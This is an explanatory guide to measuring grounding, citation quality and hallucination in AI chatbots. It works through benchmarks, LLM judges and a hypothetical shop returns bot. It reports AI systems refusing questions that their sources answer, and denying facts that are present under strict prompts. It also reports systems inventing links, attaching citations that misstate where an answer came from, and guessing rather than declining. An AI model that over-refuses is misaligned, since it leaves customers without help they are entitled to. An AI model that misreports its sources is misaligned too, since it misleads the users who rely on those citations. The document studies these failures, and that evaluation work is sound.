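FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark that uses a panel of automatic judges to assess how well models answer from a document. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The whole answer fails if any claim that needs support lacks it.

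A model could get a high score by saying almost nothing, so the judges also check whether each answer addresses the request. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" might be fully grounded, but it fails because it gives no reasons. In the first version of the benchmark, an answer failed this check only if all three judges rejected it. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

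Those three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model's score was the average of their results. The second version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. In results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3 36.2%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

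The judges' mistakes make the scores hard to interpret. On the 320 answers that people had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 42 of the 252 grounded ones. GPT-5 caught 46 but wrongly flagged 69. If the judges wrongly flagged answers at the same rates for a model that never made an unsupported claim, that model would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

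That ceiling is a rough estimate. By the same arithmetic, a model with no grounded answers would score about 42%, because the judges would miss many of its errors. But o3 scored lower, so either the judges' error rates differ between models or many of o3's answers failed to address the request.

Adding judges to a panel doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When Tamber and colleagues combined three models by majority vote, balanced accuracy rose from 84.9% with o3-mini alone to 88.0% on one set of summaries, but fell from 85.4% to 83.8% on questions and answers. A panel also costs more to run, so a team should first check that it beats its best member on claims from the team's own chatbot.

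### Where judges go wrong

A judge's error rate depends on how its prompt is worded. Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with seven prompts. When asked for one verdict on the whole answer, the model missed 94% of ungrounded answers. When asked for a label and a quotation for each sentence, it missed 32%, but it wrongly flagged 17% of grounded answers, up from 1%. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.5%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the single-verdict prompt, even though it missed nearly all ungrounded answers. Wording also affected GPT-5, a stronger model. It caught 19 of the 68 ungrounded answers in the second FACTS test with an earlier prompt and 46 with a slightly modified one.

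Bao and colleagues labelled a claim "benign" if the source didn't contain it but general knowledge or common sense supported it. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries labelled benign, possibly because it used outside knowledge to assess the claims. How an evaluator treats such claims can change a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten models when only clearly unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when debatable and benign ones counted too. For the returns bot, a judge might pass "You can get a refund on faulty goods" because that is the law in many countries, even though the policy doesn't mention faults. Telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge may help, but the shop should still test the judge on such claims.

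Many specialised classifiers can read only short texts, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, and most tests of them use short texts. Half of the FaithBench passages have between 106 and 380 words. A shop with a long policy manual may have to search it for relevant passages first, and the search may miss some. Longer evidence also slows a judge down. HaluGate's detector takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of evidence and 365 milliseconds with 16,000.

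MiniCheck compares a claim with each document separately and passes it if any one of them supports it. Suppose one page lists garden chairs as sale items and another has the rule that sale items are final. The claim that garden chairs can't be returned follows only from both pages together, so MiniCheck could flag it as unsupported. The MiniCheck paper suggests joining the documents, but its benchmark doesn't test evidence spread over several documents.

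**Numbers and dates.** The best judge of the legal answers misclassified 12 of 59 answers that contained factual inaccuracies, a category that includes wrong dates and details. Calculations may be harder still, but FACTS Grounding can't show this because it avoided prompts that required mathematical reasoning. To check the bot's claim that a kettle bought on 3 March can be returned until 2 April, the judge has to add 30 days to the purchase date. A shop can avoid this risk by having ordinary software calculate the date.

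In the first FACTS test, judges rated their own models' answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Tamber and colleagues found less sign of this favouritism: when three models judged one another's answers, none ranked itself first. The judge's strictness mattered far more. Of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 511 answers, Gemini itself marked 31 as hallucinated, o3-mini marked 52 and Llama 4 Maverick marked 71. Anyone who changes judges between two versions of a chatbot could mistake a difference in strictness for a change in the chatbot.

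A confident tone may influence a large model that judges the whole answer. vLLM warns that such judges rate longer answers higher regardless of accuracy, but offers no measurements. The risk is plausible because human evaluators were persuaded by well-argued wrong answers from the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained. If a judge were persuaded in the same way, a more fluent bot could get a higher grounding rate without making fewer unsupported claims.

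A shop can test for this by writing the same unsupported claim in two styles, such as "We'll have your refund with you within five working days" and "Refund come in five work day". If the judge passes the fluent version more often, its score depends partly on fluency. Splitting answers into short, plain claims before judging should reduce the effect, because little of the bot's style remains.

### How to validate a judge

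A shop can measure its judge's reliability by comparing it with staff on a sample of the bot's real claims. The staff should label the claims before they see the judge's verdicts, which might otherwise influence them. Suppose they label 300 claims and get these results:

| Staff label | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported (50 claims) | 40 | 10 |
| Supported (250 claims) | 25 | 225 |

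The judge flagged 40 of the 50 unsupported claims, a sensitivity of 80%, and accepted 225 of the 250 supported claims, a specificity of 90%. Because there were only 50 unsupported claims, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 67% to 89%. The interval for specificity is narrower, from 86% to 93%.

Finding enough unsupported claims can be hard if the bot is usually right. The shop could add claims from conversations that led to complaints, or insert errors into correct answers. It should report results for inserted errors separately, since they may be easier or harder to spot than the bot's own. It shouldn't build the sample from claims the judge has flagged, because that would leave out the unsupported claims the judge missed.

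Even a fairly good judge can greatly overstate the rate of unsupported claims when they are rare. Suppose 2% of the bot's live claims are unsupported. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge above would flag 16 of the 20 unsupported ones, but also 98 of the 980 supported ones. It would report that 11.4% of claims were unsupported, almost six times the true rate, and 86% of its flags would be false alarms. The shop can use the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct the overall rate, but it still won't know which of the 114 flags are wrong.

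The shop should choose its prompt on one set of labelled claims and measure the judge on another. If it tries many prompts on the same claims, the best-scoring prompt will look better than it is, partly through luck. The shop also needs a rule for replies that contain no usable verdict. *JuryProbe* marks them as failures and, for its final test with references, runs the judge again. If the shop counted them as supported, its grounding rate would be too high. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt, or starts using the bot for a new kind of question.

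Staff also disagree with one another, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge. Researchers often report this as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two employees label the same 100 claims. One marks 14 as unsupported, the other marks 15, and they disagree on five. Chance would produce about 25 disagreements, so alpha is about 0.80. A judge that matched one employee perfectly would still get five claims wrong when scored against the other's labels.

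Agreement was lower in FaithBench, even though most of the annotators were specialists. Alpha was 0.75 for clearly supported and clearly unwanted content, but fell to 0.58 when debatable cases had their own category. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Tamber and colleagues also found some mistakes in the final labels, so some of a judge's apparent errors on FaithBench may be labelling mistakes.

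Some disagreements come from an unclear rule rather than carelessness. If the bot asks for "proof of purchase" and the policy requires a receipt, one employee might accept the paraphrase, while another might object that a bank statement is also proof of purchase. The shop needs to decide which reading is right before it can tell whether the judge made a mistake. It can then add that decision to the judge's prompt.

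## How citations are checked

When a bot shows its sources, the judge should check its claims against only the pages it cites. If the judge uses everything the shop has published, even an accurate judge can pass a reply with bad citations. A customer who wants to check the reply will probably open only the page it links to. Checking the cited page would have caught the error by Air Canada's chatbot, whose reply contradicted the page it linked to.

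Citations also affect people who never open them. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* quotes a BBC warning that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a trusted brand, even if the answer is wrong.

### Four separate tests

Suppose the returns bot writes "You can return items within 30 days" and links to a page on the shop's website. An evaluator can run four tests on its citations:

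| Test | Example of a failure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page exists | The link leads to an error page | A program that opens links |
| The search step retrieved the page | The bot guesses the address of a page it never received | A record of what the search step returned |
| The page supports the sentence | The link opens the delivery page, which doesn't mention returns | A person or an automatic judge |
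| Every sentence that needs a source has one | The 30-day limit has no link | A person or an automatic judge |

A citation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Web addresses follow patterns, so a bot might produce the address of a real returns page without having received its text. The page would exist and might support the sentence, but the 30-day figure would have come from somewhere else. Usually only the operator can detect this, because outsiders can't see what the search step returned.

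An answer can also have many citations but none for the claim the user asked about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations, all attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none attached to "three months".

### Citation recall and citation precision

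The tests for support and for missing citations have standard scores. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE, which calculates them automatically:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that help support a fully supported sentence ÷ all citations

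For recall, ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites, and an entailment model decides whether they imply the sentence. A sentence with no citation scores 0. For precision, all of a sentence's citations fail if the sentence isn't fully supported. If it is, a citation fails only if it doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other citations together do.

Suppose the shop's policy is spread over several pages, and the returns bot gives this answer:

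| Sentence | Pages cited | Full support? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return items within 30 days with a receipt." | Returns | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "We refund your original payment method." | Refunds | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "You can't return garden chairs." | Sale list, sale rules | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "Refunds arrive within five working days." | Refunds | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the five citations help support their sentences, so citation precision is 80%. Both citations for the sentence about garden chairs count as helping, because the sentence follows only from the two pages together.

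If the bot dropped the link from the last sentence, precision would rise to 4/4, or 100%, although the customer would still read an invented refund time. Recall would stay at 75%. A vendor that publishes only citation precision could therefore be hiding many claims with no source.

ALCE's recall counts every sentence, so adding "Happy to help!" would lower it to 3/5. Gao and colleagues accepted this because nearly all the sentences in their data needed a source, but a support bot writes many that don't. ALCE also gives no credit for a partly supported sentence or for its citations. A shop can avoid both problems by leaving greetings out of the count and scoring each claim separately, as it would for a grounding rate.

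ALCE's labels matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement on precision was lower partly because people could mark a citation as partial support, while the entailment model could only label it as supporting or not. If the bot cites one page with the whole returns rule and another with only the 30-day limit, a person might accept the second page as partial support, but ALCE would count it as irrelevant.

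The score becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of factual questions, automatic recall rose 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only 4.6 points. On a set of "how" and "why" questions, people confirmed most of the gain. Developers who select answers this way should have staff check a sample of them.

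### The Tow Center's test of AI search tools

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, then checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were correct. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

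The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries, according to CJR. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but only 15 responses contained any expression of doubt. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses contained invented or broken URLs. A program that opens each link could detect these failures, but it would not flag the Grok 2 links that led to a publisher's homepage instead of the article.

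The 60% figure doesn't estimate how often citations fail in ordinary answers, because users rarely paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which may have made their articles harder to find. Even then, the tools could have declined to answer instead of inventing a web address. Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

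CJR also criticises tools for linking to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News, because the original publisher loses credit and visitors. An accurate copy is just as good for a reader who only wants to check a claim. A shop has more reason to care which copy its bot cites, because an old copy of its returns policy may contain outdated rules.

The Tow Center appears not to have repeated its test in 2026, so its error rates describe products that are now well out of date. The closest newer study is *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), which covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Bridgman and Owen asked the models, with web search on, about 140 Canadian news articles. Only 52% of responses linked to a Canadian news site, and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the models were asked directly for sources, between 74% and 97% of responses named a Canadian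 source, depending on the model. These figures don't measure whether the source supported the sentence beside it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news, but it concerns the accuracy of the answers.

### A hallucination score that checks only addresses

Company assistants can invent links too. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot at Bloomberg in which 55 employees sent an assistant about 4,000 questions. Some answers contained plausible links that didn't match any retrieved document. Others cited a real document that did not contain the relevant text, a problem the researchers call citation drift. Employees could also struggle to find the supporting lines in a long document, even when the citation was right.

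The researchers built a system called EvidenT to fix these problems. A language model first copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and records where each came from. An ordinary program then breaks each passage into overlapping five-word sequences and looks for them in the cited document. If more than 70% match, it keeps the whole passage. If only some match, it keeps the matching part. If none match, it searches the other retrieved documents, and either corrects the recorded source or, if it finds no good match, drops the passage. The model then writes the answer from the remaining passages.

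Kabra and colleagues compared EvidenT with two ways of simply prompting a model to add citations, using about 500 questions from the pilot and two sizes of Llama model:

| Score | Prompting alone | EvidenT |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" | 18% to 54% | 0% |
| "Groundedness" | 47% to 73% | 77% and 93% |

The 0% "hallucination" score means only that the search step retrieved every address in the answer. If the returns bot promised refunds within five working days and cited the retrieved refunds page, the answer would count as free of hallucination, even though the page has nothing on timing. EvidenT also checks its passages against the retrieved documents before it writes the answer, so its design should produce a score close to 0%.

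The filter's results show how much an address check can miss. Before correction, 24% of the smaller model's passages and 13.5% of the larger model's had the wrong address. The program found the right document for these passages among those retrieved. The hallucination score would not have counted a wrong address as an error if it belonged to another retrieved document.

The "groundedness" score is also weaker than its name suggests. Experts chose one or more documents that were sufficient to answer each question, and an answer passes if it cites at least one of them. This can be too lenient, since an answer with one good citation and four bad ones would pass. It can also be too harsh, because an answer would fail if it cited only a suitable document that the experts hadn't listed.

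Comparing EvidenT's answers with the documents they cite gives better evidence for it. About 98% of the ten-word sequences in its answers also appeared in the cited document, compared with 27% to 33% for prompting alone. Text copied at that length probably has support, but a copied sentence can still mislead if it leaves out a condition. For example, "Returns within 30 days" accurately copies part of the shop's policy but could mislead a customer without a receipt, because it omits the receipt requirement.

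### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and then search for a page to attach to each sentence. The page may support the sentence, but the bot did not use it to write the answer. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation correct if it supports the statement, and faithful only if it also influenced what the model wrote. This meaning of "faithful" is narrower than in Ragas's faithfulness score, which measures only support.

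A customer asking about the returns deadline may care only that the linked page agrees with the bot's answer. The shop should also care whether the answer came from that page, because a citation suggests that editing the page will change the answer. Suppose the bot learned from its training text that shops usually allow 30 days, and its software then attaches the shop's returns page. If the shop cuts the limit to 14 days and updates the page, the bot may still answer 30 days and cite the same page.

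Adding citations after the answer is written also tends to produce worse ones. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, then attached the closest passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model read the passages first, although the answers were almost as accurate. The model often wrote correct sentences that didn't resemble any retrieved passage, which made matches hard to find.

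A model that cites while it writes can still choose citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 12% of the time when it was chosen at random.

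In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still available.

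Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57%, because the model was different and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the added phrase reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

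Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another weakness in the test. The added words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, since it could have read the original article and then picked the wrong label. The results show that a citation can be a poor guide to an answer's source, but they don't identify the actual source.

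A shop can test its own bot more directly. Wallat and colleagues point out that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on other evidence. Staff could change "30 days" to "45 days" in a private copy of the returns page and ask the bot about returns again. If the answer changes to 45 days, the bot is using the page. If the answer still gives 30 days and links to the altered page, the number comes from another document or from the model's training, so the shop can't rely on editing that page to correct the bot.

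## How a bot can score as grounded and still fail its users

A grounding rate covers only the claims a bot makes. Suppose the returns bot replied to every question with "Please contact our support team." It would make no unsupported claims, but it wouldn't help anyone. A bot can also leave out a rule the customer needed, or faithfully repeat an outdated page, without lowering its grounding rate.

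### Refusing questions that the policy answers

A bot should abstain when its evidence doesn't contain the answer. Abstaining when the evidence does contain it is over-refusal. Suppose the shop collects 100 customer questions, and staff find that its published rules answer 80 of them:

| | Bot answers | Bot declines |
|---|---|---|
| The rules contain the answer (80 questions) | 56 | 24 |
| The rules don't contain the answer (20 questions) | 2 | 18 |

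If each answer makes one claim and only the two in the bottom row are unsupported, the grounding rate is 56/58, or 97%. But the bot turned away 24 of the 80 customers it could have helped, an over-refusal rate of 30%. The shop can't work out this rate from the total of 42 refusals, because 18 of them were correct. To find the over-refusals, it has to work out which questions its rules answer.

Operators often try to reduce hallucinations by telling a bot not to make anything up. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the downside of such an instruction. They inserted invented facts, which models could not have learned in training, into text from Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories, and quizzed four models on them. One prompt asked for the most logical answer, and a stricter version also told the model to say so if the text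 didn't contain the answer. They varied the length of the text, up to each model's limit, and where the facts appeared in it.

| Model | Faithfulness (100% means no inventions) | Stated facts found | Stated facts found at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 89% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 99% → 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 99% → 97% |
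| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 68% → 67% |

The arrows run from the ordinary prompt to the stricter one. ChatGPT-5-mini invented much less under the stricter prompt, but it also said it didn't know facts that were in the text, especially when they were deep inside a long text. A developer who tracked only faithfulness would have seen a 16-point gain and missed the false denials.

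Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "Safety Tax", but only one of the four models showed a large loss. DeepSeek became more faithful with almost no loss, and the instruction barely affected the other two. The full-length figures come from only ten quizzes per prompt, and the grader, GPT-5-mini, was apparently also one of the models tested. A three-sentence returns policy is far shorter than ChatGPT-5-mini's limit of 272,000 tokens, so the returns bot would probably lose less. The shop can check by testing the instruction on questions its policy answers and questions it doesn't.

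### Leaving out facts that matter

An answer can be incomplete without being a refusal. Coverage measures how complete it is:

coverage = relevant facts that the answer conveys ÷ all relevant facts in the evidence

Researchers often call coverage "recall" and the grounding rate "precision". They combine the two in a score called F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

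The shop's policy has four rules: the 30-day limit, the receipt, the refund method and the exclusion of sale items. Answer A gets the limit wrong but conveys the other three. Answer B conveys every rule except the exclusion of sale items.

| Answer to "How do returns work?" | Grounding rate | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Answer B | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| "Sale items are final." | 100% | 25% | 40% |

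The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so the third answer's poor coverage gives it a low score despite its perfect grounding. The same answer would have full coverage if the customer had asked only about sale items. The list of relevant facts therefore depends on the question, and someone has to write it, which is a good reason many evaluations measure only grounding.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided writing these lists by hand by using timing data from Formula 1 races. For a question about a driver's tyre strategy, a program can list the number of pit stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position. Models received the data and explained decisions like these in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the list.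 These were the results in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 88.7% | 46.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.6% | 51.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 49.5% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 48.3% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.0% | 49.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 84.4% | 82.9% |

Grok 4.3 has the highest precision and the lowest F1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest precision and the highest F1. Grok's last place on F1 means little, since it is only four points behind GPT-5.5 in second. Claude's 18-point lead is much more convincing. Claude made nearly 12 claims per explanation and Grok made about four, so although a slightly smaller share of Claude's claims were right, a reader would have learned far more from them.

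Santillana's abstract presents the 46% as a general result for the most precise model, but the figure applies only to Portuguese. In English, Grok covered 84% of the relevant facts and had the best F1 of these six models. The English ranking still changed with the metric, as DeepSeek was last on precision but third on F1. An operator should therefore measure coverage separately in each language its customers use.

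Asking for complete answers did not solve the problem. When the prompt asked five of the models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini improved, but Grok fell from 84% to 27%. Such a steep fall suggests a measurement fault, and Santillana describes one that occurred in the study's runs. The program that extracted claims sometimes failed and recorded zeros, which briefly reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers. The scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of a separate model judge, and no people checked them.

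Even a complete list of facts covers only certain kinds of claim. One model was given data about a driver holding off a rival, with a note that this protected an unnamed teammate. The model called the teammate Verstappen and added that the move had affected the title fight. The scoring program had no category for either claim, so the explanation got a perfect precision score. A checker built around the shop's four rules could miss an invented restocking fee in the same way.

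F1 treats an omission and an unsupported claim as equally bad. A bot with 80% precision and full coverage gets 89%, and so does a bot with full precision and 80% coverage. If the shop thinks that false claims do more harm, it can use a weighted version:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × coverage ÷ (0.25 × precision + coverage)

The bot with false claims then scores 83%, and the one with omissions scores 95%. A stricter rule gives no credit to an answer with a serious error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such a rule for a benchmark of 120 legal tasks. Each judge passes a document only if it meets every criterion on a checklist, and any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. The checklist tests coverage, and the zero score prevents a long, thorough document from making up for an invented fact. The FACTS Grounding benchmark also fails answers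 that don't address the request.

### Faithful answers from the wrong page

Google's summary that named Thomas Germain a hot-dog-eating champion was faithful to its source, but the source was made up. A shop's bot is more likely to go wrong because its search step fetches an unsuitable page. Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle bought in a sale last week:

| What the search step fetches | The bot's reply | Why it fails the customer |
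|---|---|---|
| An old returns page | "You can return any item within 60 days." | The shop has since changed its rules |
| The returns page for trade customers | "We'll collect the kettle free of charge." | Free collection is only for businesses |
| The delivery page | "Orders arrive within three working days." | The customer didn't ask about delivery |
| The first line of the returns page | "You can return items within 30 days with a receipt." | The rule on sale items is missing |

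All four replies have a grounding rate of 100% if the judge checks them only against the fetched text. Checking them against all of the shop's current rules would catch the first two, but the replies about delivery and the 30-day limit would still pass.

A useful extra test is whether the fetched text is sufficient, so that a careful person could answer the question from it alone. A staff member or an automatic judge can decide this from the question and the text, without seeing the bot's reply, which might influence the verdict. The delivery page and the single line about returns are both insufficient. So is the trade page, if it makes clear whom it covers. The old page passes because it answers the question completely, even though the answer is wrong. To catch that error, the shop has to track which pages are current.

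Checking sufficiency also helps a developer find the cause of a bad reply. If the text was sufficient and the bot still declined or got the answer wrong, the model or its prompt is at fault. If the text was insufficient, the bot should have abstained, though that still leaves the customer without an answer. The developer then has to fix the search step if the rule is on another page, or ask the shop to write the rule if it isn't published anywhere.

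The shop could give the bot every page at once so that it lacks the text it needs less often, but models sometimes miss facts in the text they are given. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili asked only about facts that were in the text, and even with the ordinary prompt, Claude 4.5 Haiku found only 79% of those stated outright. When it had to draw a conclusion from the facts, it was right 58% of the time. Under the stricter prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini found none of ten facts when most of them were near the middle of a full-length text, although the researchers ran only one quiz for each arrangement. Gemini and DeepSeek found nearly everything in the main test, so how much text a bot can handle depends on its model.

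### How abstention changes a hallucination rate

Publishers disagree about how to count the questions that a model declines, and this can change a hallucination rate enormously. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last three show different rates that a publisher could calculate from them:

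| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong ÷ questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI uses the first of the three rates. The second is more relevant to someone who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. By that measure the newer model looks less impressive, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

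The last rate is the one that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The models get no documents or search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. A separate model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark then has two main scores besides accuracy:

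hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. It answered 86% of those incorrectly, which is about 37% of all questions. The other 6% were partly correct or not attempted. The 86% is evidence that GPT-5.5 rarely declined to answer when it could not answer correctly, not that most of its answers were wrong.

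This hallucination rate can rise even if a model makes no additional mistakes. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 30. Its rate is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. A new version correctly answers 20 of the questions the old one declined and is otherwise unchanged. Its rate is 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, although it is plainly the better model.

A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the lowest in their test, but its accuracy was only 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, more than it answered correctly. The index would reveal this because it turns negative when wrong answers outnumber right ones. But a model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models.

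The benchmark's latest version has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67 on the index, now called the net score. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. So even the model with the best overall result gave a wrong answer to about 57% (12/21) of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate.

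Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly. But its net score is below the top three, the lowest of which is 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly and gave partial answers or none to most of the rest. Carbon would suit an operator for whom a wrong answer is very harmful, while Fable would answer more questions.

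LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. On the older version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%. Models that small can't store many specialist facts, so they probably declined most of the questions.

None of these rates predicts how often the returns bot will make something up, because the bot is given the shop's policy and most customers ask easier questions. The benchmark may still indicate what a model does when the search step finds nothing useful. A model that guesses at obscure legal facts might also guess at a missing returns rule.

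### What a wrong answer should cost

OpenAI argues that models guess because developers' tests reward guessing. A model that can't determine someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it names a random date, but it gets no credit if it abstains. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will have higher accuracy than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains, so developers who compete on accuracy will build models that guess.

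The company's post summarises a paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues that gives two causes of hallucination. The first is that a model learns from text that isn't labelled true or false. It can pick up regular patterns such as spelling, but not arbitrary facts that rarely appear, such as a pet's birthday. The second is that tests scored only on accuracy discourage the model from admitting such gaps, which later training should teach it to do.

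Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so the model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. Applied to the SimpleQA results, the rule gives these totals per 100 questions:

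| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 |

Accuracy favours o4-mini only because it doesn't penalise wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points for each one would put the other model ahead. The negative totals are a little unfair, since neither model was told about these penalties and both might have declined more questions if they had been. Still, a model that never answered would score zero and beat both of them at any of these thresholds. A penalty for wrong answers therefore needs a coverage score beside it, or an evaluator could choose a bot that never answers.

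AA-Omniscience already uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. But OpenAI argues that a few hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward accuracy, so the main tests have to change as well. Artificial Analysis has partly done this in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A model that knew half the answers and declined the rest would get 10 of these 15 points. If it instead guessed the rest and got a fifth of those guesses right, it would get 6.

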